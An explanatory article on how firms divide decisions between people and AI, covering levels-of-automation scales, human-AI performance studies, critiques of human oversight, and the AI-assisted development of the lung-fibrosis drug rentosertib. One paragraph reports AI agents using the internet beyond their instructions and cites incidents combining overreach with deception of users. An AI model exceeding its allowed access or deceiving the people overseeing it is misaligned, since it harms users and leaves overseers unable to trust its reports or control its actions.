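# How much control people keep when AI shares decisions in drug development and business

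## What does it mean for people and AI to share control of a process?

People and AI share control of a process when a computer system makes or proposes some of the decisions and people make the rest. A drug company may have a model rank candidate molecules and a chemist choose among them. A bank may let a model block a suspicious payment at once and have an employee review the case the next morning. Each firm has settled which decisions go to the AI, which stay with staff, and who is responsible for a bad outcome. These choices make up an operating model, the way an organisation divides work, decisions and responsibility among its people and systems.

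Firms often describe their operating models as being under "human control", a phrase that covers at least four arrangements. AI can advise a person, who weighs its opinion with everything else and decides. It can propose a specific action that goes ahead once a person approves. It can act by itself while a person watches and can step in. Or it can act by itself and leave a record for people to audit days or months later. A company could truthfully claim human control in all four cases, even though in the fourth an auditor learns of a decision only after its effects have begun.

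When an AI advises or proposes, a human is in the loop, meaning that the AI's output takes effect only after a person has decided on it. The human is on the loop when the AI acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. An auditor is in neither position, since an audit can change future decisions but cannot stop the one under review. Machine-learning engineers also use "human-in-the-loop" for systems in which people's feedback improves the model, as Tong (2026) does in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*. Such a system can still act without anyone's approval.

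### Ten levels of automation

The best-known scale of shared control comes from underwater engineering. In the 1970s divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and nobody could yet build a robot good enough to work down there alone. The practical question was how to split the job between a human operator and a computer, and Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, answered it with ten levels. (A teleoperator is a machine with sensors and arms that a person controls from a distance.) Two decades later Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, restated the levels in general terms. Set against the four arrangements, they run roughly like this:

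| Level | What the computer does | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Person works alone |
| 2 | Lists all the options | AI advises |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | AI advises |
| 4 | Recommends one option | AI advises |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | AI proposes, person approves |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes within a set time | AI acts, person monitors |
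| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | AI acts, person monitors |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | AI acts, people can audit |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person | AI acts, people may be able to audit |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | No human control |

At level 5, nothing happens until the person agrees, so work stops if the operator is asleep or out of the room. At level 6, actions go ahead unless the operator objects, so they all go through when no one is there. This is the practical difference between a human in the loop and a human on the loop, and it matters most when people are busy.

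Level 7 is harder to place than it looks in the table, because a person who hears of an action afterwards can undo it only if it is reversible, and otherwise can only prevent the next one. Hearing afterwards may be enough when the AI controls a storage room's temperature, but it is no use for a dose that a patient has already swallowed.

### Four functions, each with its own level

A single level of automation cannot describe a process in which computers do some jobs and people do others, so Parasuraman and colleagues divided the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting on the choice. Each function can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, regardless of the other three.

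A station in a medicines factory might check filled vials for glass fragments. Cameras photograph every vial and software scores the images, so information gathering and analysis are automatic. An inspector looks at the doubtful vials and decides which to discard, and a mechanical arm removes them. Describing how automated the station is therefore requires a separate answer for each function. Even then, the functions overlap, because the inspector never sees the vials that the software passed, and whoever set the software's cut-off has already made part of the decision.

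Parasuraman and colleagues argue that how far to automate each function should depend first on how well people perform under the resulting arrangement. Automation takes over some of an operator's work, but it also changes the work that remains and can add the new task of coordinating with the machine. Their secondary criteria include how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision or action would be.

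Tong summarises a more basic objection to such scales from the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman. A single line from manual to automatic implies that more automation always means less human control. Shneiderman instead draws two axes, one for automation and one for control, and argues that designers should aim high on both. The standard example is a digital camera, which handles light metering and image stabilisation by itself while the photographer keeps immediate control over the picture. The example works because the camera automates supporting functions and the photographer still chooses the shot. It is less reassuring when the machine delivers a finished decision and the person can only accept or refuse it.

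AI agents, systems that carry out a task of many steps by choosing actions and using tools, have produced a scale of their own. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade agents by the role left to the user:

- An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help.
- A collaborator plans and works alongside it, and can take over its tasks.
- A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
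- An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential.
- An observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues distinguish the similar roles of consultant and approver with the example of an agent that has to write a report on the economic effects of generative AI. The agent may ask a consultant what the report should contain, whereas it picks a format itself and asks an approver to confirm it. An approver is also involved only in the actions that the agent brings forward, and Feng and colleagues concede that agents may be poor at recognising which actions are consequential. They also worry that a user with little else to do may approve actions carelessly.

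Their central claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on a narrow task. If that is right, a firm can buy a better model without giving up control, though it may well feel pressure to give it up. Businesses have begun to use the scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which grades the risk of agents that companies build for themselves, adopts the five roles and ties higher autonomy to stricter governance.

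### How companies develop and make medicines

A new medicine goes through a long series of stages. In discovery, researchers pick a biological target, usually a protein involved in a disease, then look for molecules that act on it and improve the best ones. Preclinical studies test the resulting molecules in cells and animals, mainly for safety. Clinical trials then test the drug in people. Phase 1 checks safety and dose in a small group, phase 2 looks for signs of benefit in patients, and phase 3 tests the drug in hundreds or thousands of patients, often against a placebo or an existing treatment. A regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews the evidence. After approval, the company manufactures the drug at scale and keeps collecting reports of side effects. It must follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), the legally binding quality rules for making medicines, which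 cover premises, equipment, raw materials, staff training, testing and records. Under GMP, the manufacturer must document how it made each batch, and authorised staff must release the batch before it goes on sale.

GMP does not govern early discovery, where a poor choice of molecule usually wastes some weeks of laboratory work. A wrongly released batch, by contrast, can injure patients. A level of automation that is sensible in discovery may therefore be reckless in batch release.

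### One cycle of designing, making and testing

Chemists improve a molecule in cycles. They design a batch of variants, make them, test them, and use the results to design the next batch. Suppose a team wants a molecule that blocks one protein, spares its close relatives and dissolves well enough to work as a pill. The four functions could fall to people or machines as follows:

| Function | Low automation | Middle | High |
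|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Chemists read test results and search the literature | Instruments send results to a database; chemists add what they have read | Software collects the results and searches the literature |
| Analysing it | Chemists look for patterns, with a few computed properties to help | A model predicts strength and solubility; chemists question the predictions | Software retrains the model after each batch |
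| Choosing the next molecules | Chemists draw and select them | A model ranks thousands; chemists approve a shortlist | Software selects every batch within limits that chemists set |
| Acting: making and testing | Technicians work by hand or with single instruments | Robots do routine steps; technicians set up and supervise | Robots run the whole cycle; technicians deal with breakdowns |

In the row for choosing, the chemists are in the loop at the middle level and on the loop at the high level, provided somebody is watching and can stop the run. A team can automate some tasks more than others. For example, software can select molecules that people then make at the bench. Conversely, connected robots that run fixed procedures at scale can do nearly all of the acting without choosing anything. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* describes such robots and warns that people often confuse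 automation with autonomy.

*Defining Levels of Automated Chemical Design* (Goldman, Kearnes and colleagues, 2022) defines six levels by combining two sources of ideas for molecules with three ways of deciding which to make. The ideas come either from a chemist's recipe, such as a list of building blocks and reactions, or from a machine whose suggestions can surprise the chemist. Either the chemist decides which molecules to make, or the machine decides for a single round or over many rounds.

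Goldman and colleagues' rules for borderline cases show that a job title can reveal little about how much control a person has. If a machine ranks a million molecules and a chemist reviews the top 100, they still class the decision as the chemist's. This keeps the definition simple, which is reasonable for naming systems, but the machine has ruled out 999,900 molecules that no chemist looked at. In other cases, chemists review the machine's picks only to judge whether a laboratory could make them. In a 2019 project on a protein implicated in fibrosis, a model generated 30,000 structures, software cut them to 40, chemists checked whether those 40 could be made, and the laboratory made and tested six. Goldman and colleagues class that decision as the machine's, because nobody asked the chemists whether the molecules were worth making.

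At the high end, a team at the company Cyclofluidic reported in 2013 on a closed system for finding drug compounds. Models selected compounds, automated equipment made and tested them, and the results informed the next selection within an hour or two. Over 90 rounds, the system successfully made and tested 64 compounds and found strong inhibitors of a protein that drives some leukaemias. People still held a large share of control because they had fixed the pool of 270 possible compounds beforehand. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, calls this type of arrangement closed-loop autonomy and says people set the objective, the available actions and the boundaries. They exercise almost all of their control before the run starts.

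### Augmentation and synergy

A firm that knows who holds each function still needs a standard for judging whether the division is good. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) distinguish two standards: augmentation, where a person with AI does better than the person alone, and synergy, where the combination does better than either the person or the AI alone.

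An experiment they describe illustrates this difference. Participants judged cases with an AI prediction in front of them, and the researchers used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In classifying images of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%. Both tasks show augmentation, by 14 points for the reviews and 9 for the birds, but only the bird task shows synergy, because people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone.

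A firm that looked at augmentation alone would rank these two results the wrong way round. The reason is that augmentation is the sum of two quantities:

*(person with AI − person alone) = (AI alone − person alone) + (person with AI − AI alone)*

For the hotel reviews this gives 14 = 18 − 4, and for the birds 9 = −8 + 17. The last term is what the person adds to the AI's own performance. It is negative for the reviews because, in every 100 cases, people changed four more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. A manager who compared only accuracy before and after the AI was introduced would have seen it rise from 55% to 69% and credited the partnership, when the AI alone would have scored 73%.

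To find the last term, the firm has to score the AI's unreviewed output on the same cases. Researchers seldom do this. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) gathered 1,955 measurements of people working with generative AI, and only 171 included a test of the AI alone. In those 171, the combination did worse on average than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. Measuring only augmentation is sensible where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, but the firm still cannot tell from it whether its reviewers are catching errors or introducing them.

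Drug design has the same problem. Goldman and colleagues point out that when chemists correct a machine's poor choices, nobody can tell afterwards whether the machine or the chemists deserve the credit. They describe one project that did separate the two. A computer scored 170 million molecules for how well they would fit two target proteins. Chemists then inspected the 1,000 best and chose 124 to make and test, while in a parallel run the researchers took the 114 with the top scores. About 24% of the molecules in each group worked, so by that measure the chemists added nothing. But the molecules they chose included more potent ones, which may be worth more in drug discovery than a higher hit rate. No chemists worked without the computer's scores, so the project could not measure augmentation.

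## Why share decisions with AI at all, and why do critics object?

Supporters of shared control argue that people and AI catch each other's mistakes, that people know things the data leave out, and that a person must answer for the result. Some critics want more automation because human review takes time and can add errors. Others want more human authority because they think a person who only approves a machine's output controls very little.

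### Do people and AI make different mistakes?

If a chemist and a model make mistakes on different molecules, each can in principle correct the other. King wants to automate far more of science, but still calls human and machine abilities complementary. Machines can search more papers than anyone could read, track the odds of many competing hypotheses and work without tiring. People are better at handling physical objects, at the unwritten know-how of running experiments, and at telling important questions from merely easy ones.

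Lists like this go out of date quickly. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, give the example of GAIA, a test of questions that people find simple. When it came out in 2023, people scored 92% and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 15%, but AI agents have since improved substantially. Margondai and colleagues conclude that people keep a real advantage in some kinds of work, but that it has been shrinking from one benchmark to the next.

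Even when a person and a model make different errors, someone has to work out which answer is right. Suppose a chemist and a model each give a yes-or-no answer on 100 compounds. The chemist is wrong on 20 and the model on 10, including 2 that both get wrong. They disagree on 26 compounds, and the model is right about 18 of those. If the chemist settled every disagreement correctly, only 2 errors would remain. Tossing a coin for each disagreement would leave about 15 errors, five more than the model makes alone. To beat the model, the chemist has to settle at least 19 of the 26 disagreements correctly.

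In The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025), the economist David Autor and the technologist James Manyika discuss a study in which access to AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists often overrode confident predictions and followed uncertain ones over their own better judgment.

### What people know, and what they answer for

A second reason to keep people involved is that they know things no database holds. Craig Rayner, whose company Oktopi sells AI tools for drug-development decisions, gives an example in BioCentury's *The War of the Claudes is coming* (2026). Moxidectin, a drug for river blindness, was medically promising but had no commercial future, and industry had abandoned it. A small Australian non-profit revived the manufacturing programme, designed studies that each answered several questions, filled the remaining gaps with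 computer modelling and won approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Rayner, who worked on the project as a consultant, credits the team's judgment. This is a single success described by a participant, but it shows the kind of improvisation that a model trained on past programmes might not suggest.

A model's output can lead people to give less weight to the knowledge that justified keeping them involved. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, describes experiments with simulated bail and sentencing decisions. When judges, law students and lay people saw a score for a defendant's risk, they gave risk more weight relative to the other factors they were supposed to consider. Green concludes that if an algorithm leaves out something essential, its owner should fix it or stop using it rather than rely on a person to compensate.

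Shneiderman, in *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from the 2021 book *Human-Centered AI*, argues that a person or an organisation must be accountable because computers never are, legally or morally. This is a different kind of reason, because no experiment can refute it. A firm can still test whether work improves when a named person answers for it, and the result will depend on whether that person can influence the work.

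A newer argument for oversight is that AI agents sometimes exceed their instructions. In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used the internet in unintended ways (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). Firms therefore have reason to require a person's approval before an agent does anything irreversible. But the agent may also deceive that person. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against a user's intention, and 25 of them involved both overreach and deception. A supervisor who relies on the agent's own account of its work would struggle to notice, so strict limits on what the agent can access may protect the firm better. Nobody knows how common such behaviour is. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that existing US transparency laws would not cover these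 events, so the public count depends largely on what companies choose to disclose.

### The case for more automation

King argues that AI is the only feasible way to make science as productive as the world's problems require. King thinks science suits automation because its problems are narrow and nature does not try to deceive the investigator. This argument is strong in the design cycle for new molecules, where a laboratory test will expose a bad prediction within days whether or not a chemist approved it first, so approval may add only delay. The argument is much weaker in a clinical trial, where a patient's reaction exposes the mistake.

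People also struggle to review AI's work as fast as AI produces it. Rayner's example in BioCentury is the investigator's brochure, the document that tells trial doctors what is known about an experimental drug. AI can draft 90 pages of it in the time it takes to drink a coffee, but no one can properly check them that quickly. Reviewers must either skim the draft or read it carefully and lose most of the time AI saved.

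Better models make the reviewer's job even harder. In the 100-compound example, suppose an upgrade cuts the errors that only the model makes from 8 to 2, while the chemist performs as before. They now disagree on 20 compounds, and the chemist has to settle at least 19 of those correctly to improve on the model. Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, which is what one would expect if few people meet that standard.

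Autor and Manyika, writing in The Atlantic, blame the design of the radiologists' software, which was built to read scans as a radiologist does and gave doctors little help in judging when to trust it. If they are right, a system designed for collaboration from the start could do better. That is plausible, but it has to be shown for each system. Margondai and colleagues concede more to people who favour automation. They want the human role "redesigned rather than defended", so that people spend less effort producing output and more on specifying what the AI should do and verifying and overseeing its results. They admit that this shift shows up in experiments but hardly at all so far in labour-market data.

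Another reply is that counting errors gives them all the same weight. A reviewer who wrongly holds back four good batches of medicine and stops one contaminated batch has made the process less accurate, but may still have been worth the time. The case for removing reviewers is therefore strongest where mistakes have small and similar consequences, as they usually do in early discovery. King accepts that automated science could also automate error, and asks for complete records and clear accountability.

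### When approval becomes a formality

Ben Green thinks people have too little authority in most shared arrangements. Green surveyed 41 policies, including laws, bills and guidance documents, that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, but an agency can get around these restrictions by having an employee sign whatever the machine produces. Others require that officials be free to depart from the algorithm's advice. The most demanding call for "meaningful" oversight, in which officials must also understand the algorithm and weigh all the relevant information themselves.

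Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies require. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges made the opposite error, often overriding recommendations to release defendants. In several studies, they were also harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining how an algorithm works is a popular remedy, but it sometimes made people trust the algorithm more even when it was wrong.

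*State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court case, shows how confused the idea of oversight can become. The court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. As Green points out, a score can improve decisions only by changing some of them, so a score that may not change any is useless.

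If reviewers do not catch errors, their presence may do harm by making a poor system look safe enough to adopt. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm for sorting job seekers as objective and precise, but called it a mere "second opinion" when critics objected. Green adds that some uses would be unjust even with perfect reviewers, who would only make those uses harder to oppose.

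Green proposes moving the scrutiny to an earlier stage. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and win public approval. Where a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests, Green would let the algorithm decide mostly or entirely alone. Where a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, Green would have people decide without it. In mixed cases, people would do most or all of the deciding, using the algorithm only as far as research shows that it helps.

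The best reply is that poor oversight can improve. Green calls the limit on that improvement an open question and cites experiments in which people used an algorithm better after committing to their own answer. Staff who used a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors. Drug developers can also check human decisions more easily than courts can. A laboratory can test a sample of the molecules its chemists rejected and find out how often the chemists were right, but when a judge detains someone, nobody learns whether that person would have offended if released. A drug company could therefore provide the evidence Green demands that oversight works in drug discovery, and it could reasonably be asked to do so.

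### The moral crumple zone

When a shared process fails, the person nearest to the failure often gets the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that buckles in a crash to protect the driver. A person in a moral crumple zone takes the blame for a system they only partly controlled, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors. The autopilot could not work without them, and the aircraft switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. One pilot pulled the nose up, although the cure for a stall is to push it down. The angle soon became so steep that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Lowering the nose was the correct action, but each time a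 pilot did so, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion. Airbus had already begun to replace the sensors on that model, but had not yet replaced them on this aircraft.

The rules for certifying autopilots help explain the pattern. An autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. It meets that standard even if the crew cannot make sense of the emergency it hands over, so the failure counts as the pilot's.

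Something similar happened after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had failed to recognise her, and the Volvo's own emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault but would not rule out charges against the safety driver.

Blame does not always fall this way. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that no dose had been delivered. Investigators had already assigned the fault to the manufacturer when the accidents became public, after months of inquiry. Elish does not claim that operators are always innocent or that automation is a mistake. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators did shut off the pumps that would have cooled the reactor, though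 their instruments had misled them. Elish also accepts that automation has made flying much safer.

Her argument is therefore compatible with holding people responsible, provided that they have enough control over the decision. According to a NATO working group cited in the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), such control requires that people be free to choose, able to change what the system does, and able to predict how it will behave. They also need enough time to act and enough understanding of the situation. A quality manager who has ten minutes to release a batch based on an unexplained score does not meet at least two of these conditions, but still signs the record.

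### A tool or a teammate?

The words designers use for AI also affect how much control people expect to have. Tong traces the dispute to two computing pioneers of the 1960s. J. C. R. Licklider imagined the computer as a colleague, while Douglas Engelbart imagined it as a way to extend human ability.

Shneiderman firmly believes that AI should be designed as a tool rather than a teammate. Computers can hold huge databases and sense things that people cannot, and designers who imitate a human partner tend to waste these strengths. One team building a rescue robot had it send text messages describing what its camera saw, although the operators could have learned more from the video, and sooner. Calling a machine a teammate also raises expectations that it cannot meet and makes it less clear who is responsible. Shneiderman's preferred model is the Da Vinci surgical robot, whose instruments a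 surgeon guides from a console. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, likewise told Communications of the ACM that calling AI a "partner" wrongly treats it as human.

The US National Academies committee, which wrote mainly about military uses, answered Shneiderman directly. It defines a team as a group whose members depend on one another and play different roles, so a search dog can belong to one. Members need not be equal in rank or resemble humans, and the committee warns against giving AI human-like features. It expects a human-AI team to outperform either partner alone only if the people can predict what the AI will do, trust it to the right degree, decide well with its input and control it in time. The committee concedes that the AI of its day fell well short of being a good teammate, and it treats AI teammates as a goal for designers.

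Both sides want people in charge, so much of their disagreement is about vocabulary. The remaining disagreement is over whether AI should take the initiative, for instance by passing on information before anyone asks. The committee describes a study in which software served as one of three crew members controlling a remotely piloted aircraft. The software could exchange messages in simple language but did not anticipate what the others needed to know. They had to ask, which slowed the work, and as they adapted to the software, coordination broke down across the whole crew. The result supports the committee's claim that teamwork skills matter, but also Shneiderman's doubt that designers can give AI those skills. However, the software predates current language models, which may not have the same limits.

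Samu, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate or Tool?*, reviewed research on decision support and found that an AI's conversational fluency often raises people's trust in it without improving their decisions. *What's in a Name?* (2026) adds that the word "teammate" has come into use without enough evidence to justify it. Until there is enough, a firm loses little by calling AI a "tool".

### What the drug industry's advisers propose

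Consultancies and software vendors also propose ways to share decisions with AI, and they sell the work their proposals would require. McKinsey's *From linear gates to learning loops* starts from the cost of a successful new drug, which it estimates at $4 billion, up from about $2.5 billion in 2016. McKinsey proposes organising research around five linked decisions, from understanding a disease to getting the most from an approved therapy, so that the results of each inform the others. For example, a failed trial would change how a drug company picks its next target. AI agents would plan experiments and analyse options for trials, but they would not change approved protocols on their own, and people would still make clinical judgments.

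In theory, that leaves a human in the loop wherever patients are at risk. McKinsey also tells companies that scientists should trust AI's output enough to act on it, and expects the agents to take on a wider role as regulation develops. McKinsey assumes that supervision will work, an assumption Green challenges.

Rayner argues in BioCentury that a final review cannot secure accountability, citing a study in which expert reviewers missed about a third of AI-fabricated scientific abstracts even after being warned that some were fake. Rayner proposes dividing the work into pieces small enough for people to check carefully. A record would show who wrote each piece, how much AI contributed and which sources support it, and a named person would sign off the final decision. Teams would examine this record together, though Rayner warns that members who all rely on one AI system may share its blind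 spots. The plan answers Green and Elish better than McKinsey's does, because it gives reviewers a task they might manage. However, it is close to what Rayner's company sells, and neither proposal includes a controlled comparison with current practice.

### Which premises can be tested?

Much of the disagreement rests on factual claims that a firm could check with its own cases:

| Premise | A test |
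|---|---|
| People and the model make different errors | Have each judge the same cases separately and count the errors they share |
| People can tell which of them is right | Count how many disagreements they settle correctly |
| People add knowledge that the model lacks | Compare the results of overrides that cite outside facts with those of other overrides |
| Review costs more than it saves | Send cases at random to review or no review; compare hours and the cost of errors |
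| Approval is a formality | Plant known errors and count how many the reviewers stop |
| The word "teammate" distorts trust | Give random groups the same system under different names |

The claim about blame is also partly factual, since investigators can compare who controlled a failed process with who was punished for it. Other premises are moral. No experiment can establish that a defendant is owed a human judge, or how many good batches a manufacturer should be willing to hold back to stop one that would hurt someone.

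## Which decisions has AI taken over in drug discovery, and which remain with people?

At the drug companies that rely on it most, AI ranks possible targets and designs molecules. People set the limits of its search, pick from its suggestions and decide whether each drug moves to the next stage.

Rentosertib is a good drug to follow through this process because its developer, Insilico Medicine, has published papers on its discovery and its trials. It is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. The approved drugs nintedanib and pirfenidone slow the damage but do not reverse it. By the company's own account, the work on rentosertib divided as follows:

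| Step | What the AI produced | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | A ranked list of proteins | The disease, the filters on the list, and whether to pursue the top protein |
| Generating molecules | Structures and scores from 30 models | Which part of the protein to aim at, and how a molecule should attach |
| Choosing which to make | Candidates with predicted properties | Which to make and test (fewer than 80) |
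| Animal tests | No role that the company describes | Doses, comparisons and measurements |
| Trial design | Forecasts of the trial's outcome | Patients, doses, length and measurements |
| Continuing | Possibly the same forecasts | Whether to go straight to phase 3 |

### Choosing the target

Insilico's target-finding software, PandaOmics, combines several methods that each rank genes. Some methods use molecular measurements from patients' tissue, some use maps of how genes interact, and others use the text of publications, grant applications and trial records (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024, *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*). For this project, Insilico limited the list to kinases, a family of enzymes that switch other proteins on or off. It also filtered for novelty and for how easily a small molecule could block the protein, and a kinase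 called TNIK ranked first.

TNIK was therefore the best candidate within limits that people had set, and different filters could have put another protein on top. People also had to accept the result. In *How Insilico Medicine's AI identified a new IPF drug target* (Buntz, 2024), Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, says "we made the decision to pursue TNIK", although nobody had yet shown that blocking it helps against IPF. The company also wanted a target involved in ageing. Insilico's article *AI Meets IPF* leaves out these human choices when it describes the target and the drug design as discovered "entirely" using AI.

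The software had earlier research to draw on. Ren and colleagues cite studies linking TNIK to several of the biological pathways that drive fibrosis, and an older TNIK blocker had already reduced a fibrosis-like change in lung cancer cells. A biologist might have made the same connection, but one project cannot show whether anyone would have.

Insilico tested PandaOmics alone, using what it calls a time machine approach. It trained the models on data from before a certain date, then checked whether they gave high ranks to the targets that drug companies later pursued. This measures how well the software predicts which targets companies will pursue. Companies often pursue targets that later fail in patients, so a high score does not mean the software can pick targets that work.

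### Designing and choosing the molecules

A second program, Chemistry42, designed molecules to block TNIK. It ran 30 generative models at once, which shared structures and scores as they searched. Insilico's scientists had already narrowed the search by using published crystal structures of TNIK and targeting the pocket where the enzyme binds the energy-carrying molecule ATP, a standard approach for kinases. They set the software to form a particular hydrogen bond there and to favour molecules that also reached into a deeper cavity, which can help a drug avoid blocking other kinases.

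Zhavoronkov told Buntz that "we then selected the AI-designed structures" that were most novel, easiest to make and best in their medicinal properties. Software can score all of these qualities, so "we selected" could mean that chemists argued over each structure, or that they approved a list the computer had already sorted. Under Goldman and colleagues' levels of automated design, both cases would count as the chemists' decision, although the chemists would have had far more influence in the first.

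The first good compounds bound TNIK tightly, but they dissolved poorly, liver tissue broke them down quickly, and they interfered with enzymes that clear other drugs from the body. Laboratory measurements exposed these problems, and the next round of design aimed to fix them and led to rentosertib. The project took about 18 months from the search for a target to the choice of a drug candidate. Insilico Medicine (2026) gives 12 to 18 months as its usual time, compared with two and a half to four years for traditional methods.

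### Testing in animals and patients

Contract laboratories ran the animal studies. In mice whose lungs they had scarred with the drug bleomycin, rentosertib reduced the scarred area by more than half at the lowest dose and by more than three-quarters at the two higher doses. These mice differed from people with IPF in ways that faster drug design does not change. They were eight weeks old when they arrived and had a recent chemical injury, whereas IPF mostly affects people over 60 and has no known cause.

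Ethics committees had to approve the animal studies and the first human trials, so people outside the project could have stopped it. Rentosertib then went through phase 1 trials in New Zealand and China, where healthy volunteers tolerated it well.

The first evidence from patients came from a phase 2a trial, which Xu, Ren and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. Investigators at 22 sites in China randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or to one of three dose schedules for 12 weeks, without telling patients or doctors who was taking what. About half the patients were also taking one of the approved drugs. The investigators mainly checked safety, but they also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can force out after a full breath.

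According to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025), lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the 18 patients who took 60 mg once a day (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by 20.3 mL in the 17 patients on placebo (−116.1 to 75.6). The difference between the groups is about 119 mL, with a 95% range of about −10 to +250 mL by a rough calculation from the two intervals that treats the groups as independent. The result is encouraging, but the trial was too small to rule out that the drug had no effect on lung function.

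Individual measurements were also unstable. *AI Meets IPF* reports that two patients' readings changed by more than 600 mL between screening and the start of treatment, several times the apparent benefit of the drug. Insilico therefore also analysed the results without those two patients.

At 60 mg, the most promising dose, seven of the 18 patients had a serious adverse event, compared with three of the 17 on placebo. Chance could explain this gap in such small groups, but *AI Meets IPF* describes the rate of serious events as low in every group, which is too favourable. Liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment. Data on quality of life were largely inconclusive, though patients on 60 mg reported that their coughing improved. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports that a similar trial in the United States is designed for 60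 patients.

### The decision to go on to phase 3

After results like these, a company would often run a larger phase 2b trial to confirm the dose and the benefit. Insilico decided to go straight to phase 3 in China. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reported that the company was preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong at the time. Investors tend to value late-stage drugs more highly, so Insilico had a commercial reason as well as a medical one to move quickly. Carol Satler, who leads its clinical development outside cancer, said the phase 2a results had given the company confidence to go on.

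The first patient received a dose in September 2026. The trial will compare rentosertib with a placebo for a year in about 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres, with main results estimated for October 2029 in the trial registry, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The trial is much larger and longer than phase 2a, but because it is limited to one country, it will not provide the varied sample of patients from around the world that the phase 2a investigators had called for.

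Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, calls the design "surprisingly traditional". Zhavoronkov said AI speeds up the work before human trials, but once those trials begin, "you're moving with the speed of traffic."

Insilico credits one AI tool, inClinico, with predicting and improving the programme's trial outcomes, but its leaders do not seem to treat those predictions as conclusive. At a Shanghai forum in September 2026, co-chief executive Feng Ren said the whole company was a little nervous because nobody knew whether phase 3 would succeed. He also asked whether any AI method could predict a phase 3 result before a company spends the money, as reported by 林 (2026) in *AI到底能不能提高药物研发成功率？* ("Can AI actually raise the success rate of drug development?").

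### How other companies divide the work

Recursion, a US drug company, shares some of these decisions with other firms. It had five drugs in clinical trials by August 2026, according to *Recursion Pharmaceuticals Q2 Earnings Call Highlights* (Rich, 2026). Its AI platform proposes targets to the drug maker Genentech, which chooses which to pursue. Recursion (2026) announced that Genentech had moved a first neuroscience target into a joint discovery programme. Because Genentech commits its own resources, its scientists have a stronger reason to question a proposal than a team reviewing proposals from its own company's platform. When they accept a target, they are still judging only that it is worth studying.

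Recursion's most advanced programme used AI for a different decision, matching an existing molecule to a disease. Recursion licensed the molecule, REC-4881, from Takeda and is developing it as a treatment for familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited disease in which polyps grow in the bowel and can become cancerous. The company and the FDA have agreed on the design of a phase 3 trial, including a new polyp-based measure of benefit, and Recursion plans to start the trial in the second half of 2027, according to *Recursion Secures FDA Alignment on Phase 3 Design* (Griffith, 2026).

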